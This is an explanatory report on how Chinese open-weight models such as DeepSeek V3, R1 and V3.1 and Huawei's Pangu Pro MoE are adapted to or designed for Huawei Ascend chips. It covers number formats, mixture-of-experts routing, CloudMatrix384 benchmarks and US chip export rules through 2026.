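# Co-design of Chinese open-weight AI models and Chinese AI chips

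## The chips, number formats, software and export rules involved

Co-design of Chinese AI models and chips means that model developers and chipmakers each design their products with the other's in mind. Most of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese lab publishing such models. The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The American company Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, while its Chinese rival Huawei calls its own NPUs and sells them under the name Ascend. The main Ascend chip of 2025 was the 910C, and the main ones of 2026 are the 950PR and 950DT.

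DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). US export rules have made chips of that class hard for Chinese firms to buy, and Chinese labs have put increasing effort into making their models work on Ascend chips. Judging their progress requires some knowledge of how an accelerator runs a model.

### Training, prefill and decode

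A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers it multiplies with to predict the next token from the previous ones. In training, chips repeatedly run batches of text through the model (the forward pass), measure the error in its predictions, work backwards through every layer to find how much each weight contributed to that error, and adjust the weights slightly. They must hold intermediate results and corrections as well as the weights, and the largest training runs require tens of thousands of chips to keep exchanging data. Inference, the use of the finished model, needs only the forward pass, and one copy of a model runs on far fewer chips. A chip can therefore run a finished model well but be a poor choice for training one.

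Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It applies each weight it loads from memory to every token, so a 4,000-token prompt uses each loaded weight 4,000 times, and the speed of arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The chip has to load the weights again for each new token and does very little arithmetic with them, so decode is limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that memory can deliver. Operators reduce this bottleneck by decoding for many users together, since one load of the weights can then serve all of them.

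A language model uses all the earlier tokens to generate each new one. To avoid recomputing them, the server keeps a separate KV cache for each conversation, which stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. Zhao and colleagues put the cache at about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3's cache is smaller because it uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values into one shorter list. Over a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the cache reaches about 7 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3 and 52 for Llama, and the chip must read all of it again for each new token.

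Huawei has split its 2026 chips between the two stages, with the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode. According to the research group Epoch AI, both use the same compute die. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second. Accelerators usually use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. HBM is the scarcest part of a Chinese accelerator. Huawei says both chips use its own kind of HBM, but Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph and supply figures that the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory. That would explain the split, since Huawei could save its real HBM for decode, which needs it most. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 950DT is roughly half as fast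 as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, but has comparable memory bandwidth.

### Mixture of experts

A dense model uses all its weights to process each token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides much of each layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues report that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the dense Llama model, which has fewer parameters in total.

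All the experts still have to be in memory, and there are too many to fit on one chip. Operators therefore spread them over many chips, which is called expert parallelism, and the chips then have to send each token's data to whichever chips hold its assigned experts.

Partway through DeepSeek-V3, a token is a list of about 7,000 numbers on one chip, chip A. A small routing network picks 8 of the current layer's 256 experts to process the token, and one further expert, shared by all tokens, processes it too. Chip A sends the list to the nine chips that hold these experts, using one byte per number, or 63 kilobytes in total. Each expert returns a list of the same length at two bytes per number, or 126 kilobytes for all nine. Chip A combines the results and the token goes on to the next layer, where the router picks a different eight experts. Over 61 layers, one token causes more than 11 megabytes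 of traffic.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how this limits speed. If each chip handles 32 tokens at a time over a network connection of 50 gigabytes per second, sending the data out and back once takes 121 microseconds. With two batches alternating, one computing while the other communicates, each layer takes 242 microseconds and the whole model takes 14.76 milliseconds per token. Each user could therefore get at most about 67 tokens per second, however fast the processors. With links of 900 gigabytes per second, as in Nvidia's GB200 racks, the theoretical limit rises to about 1,200.

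The wiring between chips can matter as much as the chips. Nvidia's rack joins 72 GPUs with fast links, while Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 Ascend 910 chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes running DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with V3's architecture, on the Huawei system with exactly one expert on each die. Epoch AI considers these large systems the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia.

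### Number formats

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign. A group of bits called the exponent gives a power of two, which sets the number's rough size. The remaining bits, called the mantissa, give the digits. The number 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², so its sign is positive, its exponent is 2 and its mantissa encodes the .625.

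More exponent bits widen the range of sizes a number format can cover, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighbouring numbers. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. A common form of the 8-bit format FP8 has 4 and 3. Between 6 and 7, this form of FP8 can hold only 6.5, so 6.7 is rounded to 6.5, compared with 6.6875 in BF16. Its largest value is 448, while BF16's is about 3.4 × 10^38. To fit numbers into FP8's narrower range, software divides each block of them by a common scaling factor and stores the factor alongside. One format for these factors, UE8M0, holds only powers of two.

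Neural networks tolerate this coarseness surprisingly well. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 1,340 gigabytes in BF16 and 671 in FP8, so holding them requires ten 950DT chips in BF16 and five in FP8, not counting memory for the KV cache. Decoding is also faster because there is less data to read. Fetching 37 billion weights at 4 terabytes per second takes 18.5 milliseconds at two bytes each and a little over 9 at one byte. Arithmetic is also faster, because a multiplier for short numbers takes up less silicon and a chip can fit more of them. In a compilation of Huawei's published specifications, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists the Ascend 950's matrix units as twice as fast in its 8-bit floating-point formats as in 16-bit ones, and four times as fast in the 4-bit format MXFP4.

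A chip gets the arithmetic gain only in number formats its circuits support. It must convert numbers in any other format before multiplying them. For the Ascend 910, Zuo and colleagues converted DeepSeek-R1 to INT8, which stores evenly spaced whole numbers and has no exponent. Rounding that is harmless in one format may do harm in another, so engineers have to test the converted model against the original.

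### The software between a model and a chip

An open-weight release consists of the weights and a description of how to combine them. In principle, any computer with enough memory can run it. Running it fast enough to justify the cost of electricity requires several layers of software, most of them specific to one make of chip.

A user's request first reaches a serving framework such as the open-source SGLang, which groups requests into batches, assigns them to chips and keeps track of the KV caches. For each step of the model, the framework calls a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the accelerator, such as a matrix multiplication. Programmers build kernels with the chipmaker's compilers, libraries and software platform, which is CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Huawei. The hardware beneath this software consists of the processor, its memory and the interconnect to other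 chips.

Most of the difficulty is in the kernels. A good kernel keeps the arithmetic units busy by splitting the work into pieces that just fit in the chip's internal memory and fetching the next piece while the current one is being processed. The best size and order of the pieces depend on the chip. The Ascend 950 runs matrix multiplication on Cube cores and most other arithmetic on Vector cores, with two Vector cores for each Cube core. A programmer has to divide every operation so that neither kind of core sits idle, and a kernel written for an Nvidia GPU doesn't include this division.

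Differences in memory access cause problems even within the Ascend line. According to Lockwood, the smallest block that the 950 fetches from memory is 128 bytes, down from 512. A kernel that reads scattered 128-byte items would therefore waste three quarters of its memory traffic on an older Ascend and none on the 950. Code optimized for the 512-byte minimum may well run slower than necessary on the 950.

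Nvidia's customers have had many years to find and fix problems in CUDA. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's software for Ascend chips, far less mature, and expects the chips to trail Nvidia's by more in practice than their specifications suggest. Good Ascend kernels are therefore valuable, and whoever writes them effectively determines how much of the hardware's performance a Chinese lab can use.

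### US export rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. Its main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP): a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that doubles its speed by halving its number format gains nothing on this measure. The steps that matter are these:

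- On 7 October 2022 BIS introduced controls on advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and Nvidia answered with the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips.
- In October 2023 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits so that they covered the H800 as well.
- In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to HBM, which Huawei had been buying abroad.
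- On 13 January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* sets out, required licences for advanced chips worldwide; in May the Trump administration declined to enforce it.
- In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits for China, and three months later it reversed course, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
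- On 15 January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for Nvidia's stronger H200 and similar chips, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and capping shipments to China at half the number shipped to US customers.
- On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence wherever they operate, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.
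- On 19 November 2026 a rule on remote access took effect, under which exporters need a licence for chips that they know will go into a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered firms with significant computing power.

The threshold in the last rule is 12 million TPP, equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule and adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote use into line with existing limits on shipment.

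On paper, a Chinese company can still buy an H200 with a licence in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed requests to sell China 3.4 million chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, of which BIS had approved more than 879,000. Few of them have reached the mainland. China also requires import licences, and the first H200s to arrive under them came only in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 chips are waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, while several large internet companies have received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company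 was no longer shipping its licensed chips to China, but gave no reason. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to Huamani and Rugaber's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

Chinese labs face pressure to use Huawei's Ascend chips from Beijing as well as from Washington. A lab that moves a model to Ascend in 2026 may be responding to either, and outsiders cannot tell which from the move alone.

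### Compute-based governance

These rules are the largest existing case of compute-based governance, the attempt to steer AI development by controlling, measuring or monitoring the computing power it needs. Governments like this approach because chips are physical objects that few factories can make, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Export licences control who gets the chips. The AI Diffusion Rule also relied on measurement, using computing power as a stand-in for capability. It required licences to export the weights of closed models whose training had taken more than 10^26 operations, but did not cover open-weight models. The January 2026 rule adds monitoring, since applicants must list the chips' remote users in China and several other countries. BIS says its November rule is meant to hinder companies from countries of concern in training advanced models on US chips (quoted in Johnson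 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). All these measures depend on chips being within the government's reach, so how well Chinese models run on Chinese chips bears directly on the dispute over whether such controls work.

### Port, day-0 support and co-design

"Runs on Ascend" can refer to a port, day-0 support or co-design. In a port, engineers make a finished model run on a chip it wasn't designed for. Day-0 support means that working, tuned software for the chip exists on the day the model is released. In co-design, the lab chooses features of the model with the chip's strengths and limits in mind, or the chipmaker chooses features of the chip with the model's needs in mind.

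A port is the easiest to establish. It requires code that runs the model on the new chip and measurements of speed and accuracy. Zuo and colleagues supply both for DeepSeek-R1. Their system produced 1,943 tokens per second per NPU during decoding while keeping the wait for each token under 50 milliseconds, and the INT8 version was about as accurate as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. They call their optimisations co-designed with the hardware. That is fair for the kernels and the number format, but they did not redesign the model itself.

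Evidence of day-0 support should show that kernels for the new model were public or in use by customers on release day, and that measured speeds are reasonably close to what the chip can do. An announcement that a chip "supports" the model may mean only that someone got it to produce text. If the support is real and the architecture is new, the chipmaker almost certainly had details of the model in advance, because tuning kernels takes time. This is good evidence that the two companies cooperated before the launch, but it doesn't show whether the chip influenced the model's design.

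Co-design is hard to prove from outside. The best evidence is an account by the designers that ties a feature to a specific property of the chip, ideally with a comparison of the alternatives they rejected. Zhao and colleagues do this for Nvidia's hardware, explaining how FP8 arithmetic and the properties of the network shaped DeepSeek-V3. Without such an account, a feature that helps on Ascend but not on an Nvidia chip would be fairly strong evidence, provided that the lab could have known the chip's specifications before it settled the architecture. On the chip side, the equivalent would be a new circuit or format that a lab had asked for.

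A good match between a model and a chip is, by itself, weak evidence of co-design. A smaller KV cache helps on any chip that is short of memory bandwidth, including Nvidia's, so a lab would want one even if it weren't designing for Huawei chips. Some matches are coincidental. CloudMatrix384 suits MoE models very well, but Zuo and colleagues write that its initial design predates the widespread adoption of MoE models.

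## January to July 2025: moving Nvidia-trained models to Ascend

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. DeepSeek trained both on Nvidia H800s, so running them on Ascend chips meant adapting finished models. Looking back, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) wrote in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that only Nvidia's CUDA software had worked on launch day.

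That claim is probably a little too strong. DeepSeek's installation notes for V3 list AMD GPUs and Huawei's Ascend among the supported hardware. A timeline in Caixin Global (2025) dates Ascend-based service of V3 by SiliconFlow, a Beijing company that runs models for others, to December 2024, and gives cost as the reason. But Caixin labels the timeline AI-generated, and the list of supported hardware doesn't show how fast V3 ran on those chips. CUDA was at least the only platform with full, tuned support.

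### The first ports

DeepSeek published V3's weights only in FP8, a number format that the Ascend chips of the time could not multiply in. It also supplied a script for converting them to BF16, which doubled their size, and from 4 February 2025 developers could get converted models from Huawei's Ascend community site. Huawei Cloud Developer Alliance's *Deploy DeepSeek‑V3 on Ascend* specifies four servers with eight chips each, which works out at 42 gigabytes of weights per chip before any KV cache. The original FP8 weights would just fit in the memory of nine 80-gigabyte Nvidia H800s.

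Most users never had to do this themselves. Jiang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Huawei's cloud division and SiliconFlow worked through the Lunar New Year holiday and opened a service for both models on Ascend chips on 1 February. Huawei Cloud said the service matched the performance of premium GPUs. The chips were 910Bs, the 910C's predecessor, according to AleksandarK in *Huawei Ascend 910B Accelerators Power Cloud Infrastructure for DeepSeek R1 Inference*.

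Open-source support took longer. In mid-2025, vLLM Ascend, the Ascend plugin for the serving framework vLLM, was still gaining basic functions for DeepSeek's models. Its *Release note* from that time lists "initial support" for processing long prompts in pieces with V3's type of attention.

These ports were quick. The Huawei Cloud service opened about five weeks after V3's release and less than two weeks after R1's. The R1 interval is weaker evidence of speed, because R1 has V3's architecture and the same kernels serve both.

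### How fast was the 910C?

The 910C has two identical dies in one package, with eight stacks of HBM in total. Each die has 24 Cube cores and 48 Vector cores, which compute in BF16, FP16 and INT8.

In early 2025 Tom's Hardware, in *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference performance*, attributed the 60% figure to tests by DeepSeek's researchers. The Standard, in *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia*, reported "up to" 60%, citing an article on the WeChat account AGIHunt. Connatser quoted an X post by a user named Jin, who said that developers had experienced 60% and that hand-written kernels did better. The figure is at best an informed impression, because it was reported without the model, number format, prompt length or number of simultaneous users, any of which can change the ratio considerably. Tom's Hardware was still citing it in August 2026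 as the result of DeepSeek's testing.

Huawei and SiliconFlow published much better measurements in June 2025, when they described their CloudMatrix384 system. They had to overcome how closely DeepSeek had fitted V3 to Nvidia's hardware.

### What DeepSeek designed for the H800

Zhao and other DeepSeek engineers, including the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained their choices in May 2025. To make the H800 comply with export rules, Nvidia had cut the bandwidth of NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The 400 is the total for both directions, so a GPU can send at 200 gigabytes per second. Each GPU also has a 50-gigabyte-per-second InfiniBand connection to other servers.

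Because NVLink was slowed, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each matrix multiplication and exchange partial results in every layer. DeepSeek instead used expert parallelism and assigned different layers to different GPUs, with a schedule that overlaps communication and computation.

The slower InfiniBand links between servers then limited expert parallelism. If V3's 256 routed experts are spread evenly over eight servers with eight GPUs each, the eight experts chosen for a token may all sit on different servers, and the token's data has to cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek therefore restricted the router to experts on at most four servers per token, which cuts the worst case to four crossings. The sending GPU transmits one copy to each of those servers, and a GPU there forwards it over NVLink to any others that need it. Each copy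 then serves two experts on average, and NVLink is four times as fast as InfiniBand, so the forwarding doesn't become a bottleneck.

This is co-design in the strict sense, because the layout of a cluster determined which experts a token could use. It is less clear how much of this was due to export controls. On an unrestricted H100, NVLink is about nine times as fast as InfiniBand, so the same rule would save traffic there too. Avoiding tensor parallelism is a more direct response to the cut in NVLink bandwidth. The controls also limited the cluster's size. Its network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints kept it to just over 2,000.

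DeepSeek trained in FP8 because the format saves memory and time on any GPU that supports it; export rules had little to do with the choice. The difficulty is rounding error, which DeepSeek limited by giving every 128 activations (the numbers passing through the model) and every 128-by-128 block of weights their own scaling factor, so that one unusually large number could affect only its own block. Nvidia's chips of that generation were poorly suited to this method. Their matrix units keep only 13 bits after the binary point when adding up FP8 products and cannot apply the scaling factors, so software has to keep moving partial sums to the general-purpose cores. In DeepSeek's trial runs on models of 16 and 230 billion parameters, FP8 training still came within 0.25% of BF16's accuracy.

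DeepSeek also devised a logarithmic number format for the data that GPUs send each other. With 8 bits, it preserved accuracy better than FP8. But DeepSeek dropped the format because the H800 computes logarithms and exponentials too slowly. Encoding and decoding would have added 50 to 100% to the communication time.

From these experiences Zhao and colleagues drew up requests to chipmakers:

- more precise addition in the matrix units, with scaling factors applied there too;
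- a separate processor for communication, since DeepSeek had to spend up to 20 of each H800's processing blocks on moving data during training;
- one network for traffic within and between servers, so that software no longer has to forward data from one to the other;
- built-in circuits for compressing data on its way between chips.

DeepSeek had been making such requests since it launched V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has a section of suggestions for communication and compute hardware, which any chipmaker could read. Zhao and colleagues pointed to Nvidia's Blackwell generation as an example of built-in scaling, and to Huawei's Unified Bus as a new way of merging the two networks. The mention of Huawei is evidence that DeepSeek was following Huawei's work, but not that either company had changed a product for the other.

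### CloudMatrix384

Unified Bus is the network that connects the chips in CloudMatrix384. Huawei could not make or buy a chip as good as Nvidia's best, so it built a larger system out of weaker ones. The slides *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025) compare this system with Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. Huawei's system reaches 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with 180 for Nvidia's, and its total memory bandwidth is 1,229 terabytes per second, compared with 576. Each Huawei chip has a little under a third of the computing speed of an Nvidia chip and about 40% of the memory bandwidth.

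Adding chips helps only if they can exchange data fast enough. The 384 NPUs fill 12 racks, and another four hold only switches. Copper cables cannot carry such fast signals that far, so Huawei used optical links throughout. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that these links use 6,912 transceivers. They note that Nvidia announced a similar 256-GPU system in 2022 but never put it into production, because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Zuo and colleagues report that in Huawei's network, bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and the added delay is less than a microsecond.

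For DeepSeek-R1, Zuo and colleagues divided the machine into separate pools for prefill, decode and caching. A new request can go to any prefill group with spare capacity. Each group has 16 NPUs, or 32 dies, and each die holds eight of the 256 routed experts, a copy of the shared expert and one spare copy to relieve a busy expert. The system checks whether the cache pool has KV entries for the beginning of the prompt, which it will if the prompt continues an earlier conversation. The prefill group processes the rest of the prompt, produces the first token and sends the KV cache to the decode group, which generates the remaining tokens. The decode group has 160 NPUs, with a single expert on each of its 320 dies.

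The cache pool consists of ordinary memory attached to the system's CPUs. In a conventional cluster, a chip can read such memory at about 256 gigabytes per second in its own server but only about 25 from another server. The scheduler therefore tries to send a returning user to the server that holds the earlier conversation, even if that server is busy. On CloudMatrix384, every NPU can reach the whole pool at about the same speed, so the scheduler can pick any free group.

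Decoding also required new kernels. An NPU normally sends data through a separate copying engine, which takes time to start, and this delay recurs in every MoE layer. Huawei's kernels instead let the Vector cores write directly into another chip's memory. They also convert each token's data to INT8 before sending it, which reduces a message from 14 kilobytes to 7.5 kilobytes.

Zuo and colleagues compared their results with published figures for Nvidia GPUs, all for R1 or V3:

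| System | Prefill, tokens per second per chip | Decode, tokens per second per chip | Decode tokens per second per teraflop of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 | 0.93 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 2,325 | 1.17 |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| 910C, CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 1,943 | 1.29 |

Per chip, the 910C reached about 90% of the H100's throughput in both stages. That is far above the 60% of a few months earlier, though the conditions differ. The decoding tests used batches of 128 requests on the H100 and 96 on the 910C, and both assumed that guessing one token ahead succeeds 70% of the time. Huawei, which makes the 910C, produced its figures after months of tuning, and the comparison is with SGLang as it was in the first half of 2025.

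Zuo and colleagues put more weight on the last column, where Huawei leads. Tom's Hardware reported the paper as finding that CloudMatrix384 can outperform Nvidia's chips. But dividing by peak computing speed favors the 910C, which has nearly as much memory bandwidth as an H100 and only about three quarters of its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Decoding speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, so a chip with less unused computing capacity scores higher on this measure even if it serves users no faster.

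The small gain from alternating two batches to hide network delays is better evidence for the design. The technique raised decoding throughput by only 6 to 9% on CloudMatrix384, while SGLang's developers had reported 35% on H100 clusters. Huawei's chips gained less because they spent less time waiting for the network. But the usual trade-off between speed for each user and total output remained. When Zuo and colleagues required a token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50, throughput fell by almost three quarters, to 538 tokens per second per chip.

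Patel and colleagues estimated that CloudMatrix384 draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, or 2.5 times as much per unit of computing speed and 1.9 times as much per unit of memory bandwidth. They did not consider this a serious drawback in China, which has plenty of power and a shortage of chips. The chip shortage also weakens that argument, because each system uses 768 compute dies and 3,072 stacks of HBM. In early 2025 few of these were made in China. Patel and colleagues wrote that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made the large majority of the dies, which Huawei obtained through another company, Sophgo, despite sanctions. Samsung had supplied most of the memory.

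The port of DeepSeek's model to CloudMatrix384 is the best documented of the period. The kernels, number format and division of work all suited the hardware, but DeepSeek had designed the model for the H800, and some of its design choices no longer served a purpose. The rule limiting each token to four servers saved nothing, because a chip could communicate with other servers almost as quickly as with chips in its own. DeepSeek's work on FP8 was also of no direct use, because the Ascend chip had no FP8 circuits.

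### Pangu Pro MoE

The CloudMatrix384 figures also suggest that a model designed for Ascend might run faster if it balanced work more evenly among its experts. The paper's prefill speed of 6,688 tokens per second per chip is a projection that assumes perfect balance. The measured speed was 5,655, or 15% lower. The usual remedy for imbalance, which Huawei also used, is to place spare copies of popular experts on other chips.

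Huawei's own model developers changed the router instead. *Pangu Pro MoE* (Pangu Team, 2025) describes a model that has 72 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The team trained it on about 4,000 Ascend NPUs. The model's routed experts are divided into equal groups, normally one per chip, and the router must choose the same number of experts from each group for every token.

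A small case shows the effect. Four chips hold 24 experts, six on each, and a token needs eight. Suppose an ordinary router's eight favourites are distributed like this:

| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 | Chip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary router | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grouped experts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If each expert takes one unit of time, the ordinary layer takes four units, because the token cannot move on until chip 2 has finished. The four chips could have done 16 units of work in that time but did only eight. With grouped experts, the router picks the best two on each chip, so the layer takes two units. The team measures imbalance as the difference in load between the most and least busy chips, divided by the number of tokens. In this example, grouping reduces it from 4 to 0.

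The drawback is that a token doesn't always get its highest-ranked experts. In this example, three lower-ranked experts on chips 1 and 4 replace two higher-ranked ones on chip 2 and one on chip 3.

The differences partly cancel out when a batch contains many tokens. The Pangu Team simulated 16 tokens, each sent to eight of 64 experts at random, with the experts spread over eight chips. Some imbalance was almost certain. Each chip receives 16 visits on average, but by a rough calculation the busiest gets about 21, so the layer takes around a third longer than it would with an even split. Real routers choose some experts more often than others, which tends to increase the imbalance. Pangu Pro MoE also has 64 experts and uses eight per token, but it takes exactly one from each of eight groups. During training, this cut the largest difference in running time between chips by more than half, though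 in theory the difference should have disappeared.

The model's dimensions are much stronger evidence of design for Ascend than its balanced routing, which would help on Nvidia's chips as well. The team simulated candidates of 60 to 80 billion parameters, with different widths and numbers of layers and experts, using the computing speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connections of two Ascend products, the 300I Duo and the 800I A2. A wider model sends more data in each message between chips, while a deeper one sends more messages, so the best compromise depends on the delay and bandwidth of the connections. The team chose 48 layers with a width of 5,120 because this candidate gave the best throughput on both products within fixed limits on the wait for each token. On the 800I A2, the finished model produced 1,148 tokens per second per card, or 1,528 with a method for guessing several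 tokens ahead, and was faster than dense models of 32 and 72 billion parameters.

This meets the test for co-design with Ascend, but it took no cooperation between companies. Huawei made both the model and the chip, so its model team could put the hardware's specifications into a simulator.

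## August to December 2025: a number format for future Chinese chips and a shared kernel language

DeepSeek released V3.1, an update of V3, on 21 August 2025. Its announcement on the messaging app WeChat mentioned that the model used a "UE8M0 FP8 Scale", which the company explained in a comment underneath. Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* translates the comment as "UE8M0 FP8 is designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips" (UE8M0 FP8是针对即将发布的下一代国产芯片设计). The comment gave no further detail. Huawei had designed Pangu Pro MoE for its own chips, whereas DeepSeek was an independent lab publicly linking a feature of its model to Chinese chips that were not yet on sale.

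DeepSeek did not name a chipmaker. It also did not say whether the chips were for training or inference, and did not respond to questions, according to Jiang's *DeepSeek’s ‘UE8M0 FP8’ innovation seen as boost for China’s AI self-sufficiency*. The distinction between training and inference mattered because the Financial Times had reported earlier that month that DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Ascend chips. Goldman's (2025) *Fortune* article, *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, described the model as optimized for Chinese chips, which goes further than DeepSeek's comment.

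Chinese chip shares jumped the next day. Jiang reports gains of 20% for the chip designer Cambricon, 18% for the chip manufacturer Hua Hong and 10% for its larger competitor SMIC in Hong Kong. The newsletter Interconnected notes that 20% was the exchange's daily limit, and that Cambricon rose another 11% on the next trading day.

These gains are poor evidence about the engineering, because investors had other reasons to buy. Caixin Global says a report that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on the H20 came out the same Friday, and KrASIA says that pause started the rally. Fortune (2025) also mentions that Beijing was encouraging local chips and that Cambricon's revenue had grown about 44-fold in a year, to $402.7 million for the first half of 2025. The consultancy Trivium China wrote in *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025) that the markets appeared to have misunderstood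 the comment.

### Block scaling with powers of two

The phrase "UE8M0 FP8" combines two formats. V3.1's weights are ordinary FP8 numbers with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. Their scaling factors use UE8M0, which stands for unsigned, 8 exponent bits and 0 mantissa bits. Without mantissa bits, a scaling factor can only be a power of two, such as 1/128 or 1/64.

Suppose the largest value in a block is 3.1. FP8 can hold numbers up to 448, so the factor that uses its whole range is 3.1 ÷ 448, or about 0.0069. Dividing 3.1 by this factor gives 448, and multiplying by it again recovers 3.1. But UE8M0 can hold only powers of two, so the software rounds the factor up to the next one, 1/128 (about 0.0078). Dividing 3.1 by 1/128 gives 396.8, which rounds to 384 because FP8 can hold only multiples of 32 in this part of its range. Multiplying 384 by 1/128 gives 3.0, about 3% less than the original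 value.

Other values in the same block may come out better or worse:

| Original value | Stored value with the exact factor | Stored value with UE8M0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.993 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.886 | 0.875 |

With 3 mantissa bits, rounding can change a number by up to about 6% whichever factor the software uses, or by more if the number is very small. UE8M0 mainly changes which numbers get the larger errors. It also slightly reduces the usable range, because a factor that has been rounded up can be almost twice as large as necessary, and a few more of the smallest values in the block then become zero. Rounding up loses less than one doubling of range, while *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (Mishra, Stosic and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nvidia, reports that FP8's largest number is 17.8 doublings above its smallest.

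In return, the circuits become much simpler. To multiply two blocks, a chip multiplies their FP8 numbers in pairs, adds up the products, and applies both scaling factors to the sum:

result = X₁ × X₂ × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …)

If the factors X₁ and X₂ are 2^m and 2^n, their product is 2^(m+n), so the chip only has to add the small whole numbers m and n and change the exponent of the two blocks' dot product. V3 used 32-bit floating-point factors, which require multiplying 24-bit numbers for every pair of blocks, and the area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the numbers' length. The H800's matrix units have no circuits for applying the factors, so DeepSeek did this in software for V3.

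UE8M0 saves little memory. For each block of 128 activations, V3 stored 128 bytes of FP8 numbers and a 4-byte factor. UE8M0 shortens the factor to one byte, which reduces the total from 132 bytes to 129, or by about 2%. Architects' Tech Alliance's *How DeepSeek‑V3.1's New FP8 Precision Supercharges Domestic Chip Performance* credits the format with cutting memory use by up to 75%, but only the factors themselves shrink by that much. The shorter factor is more useful for allowing smaller blocks. With one-byte factors, a chip can use blocks of 32 numbers with the same relative overhead as V3's blocks of 128, and an unusually large number then affects fewer neighbours.

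### An industry standard from 2023

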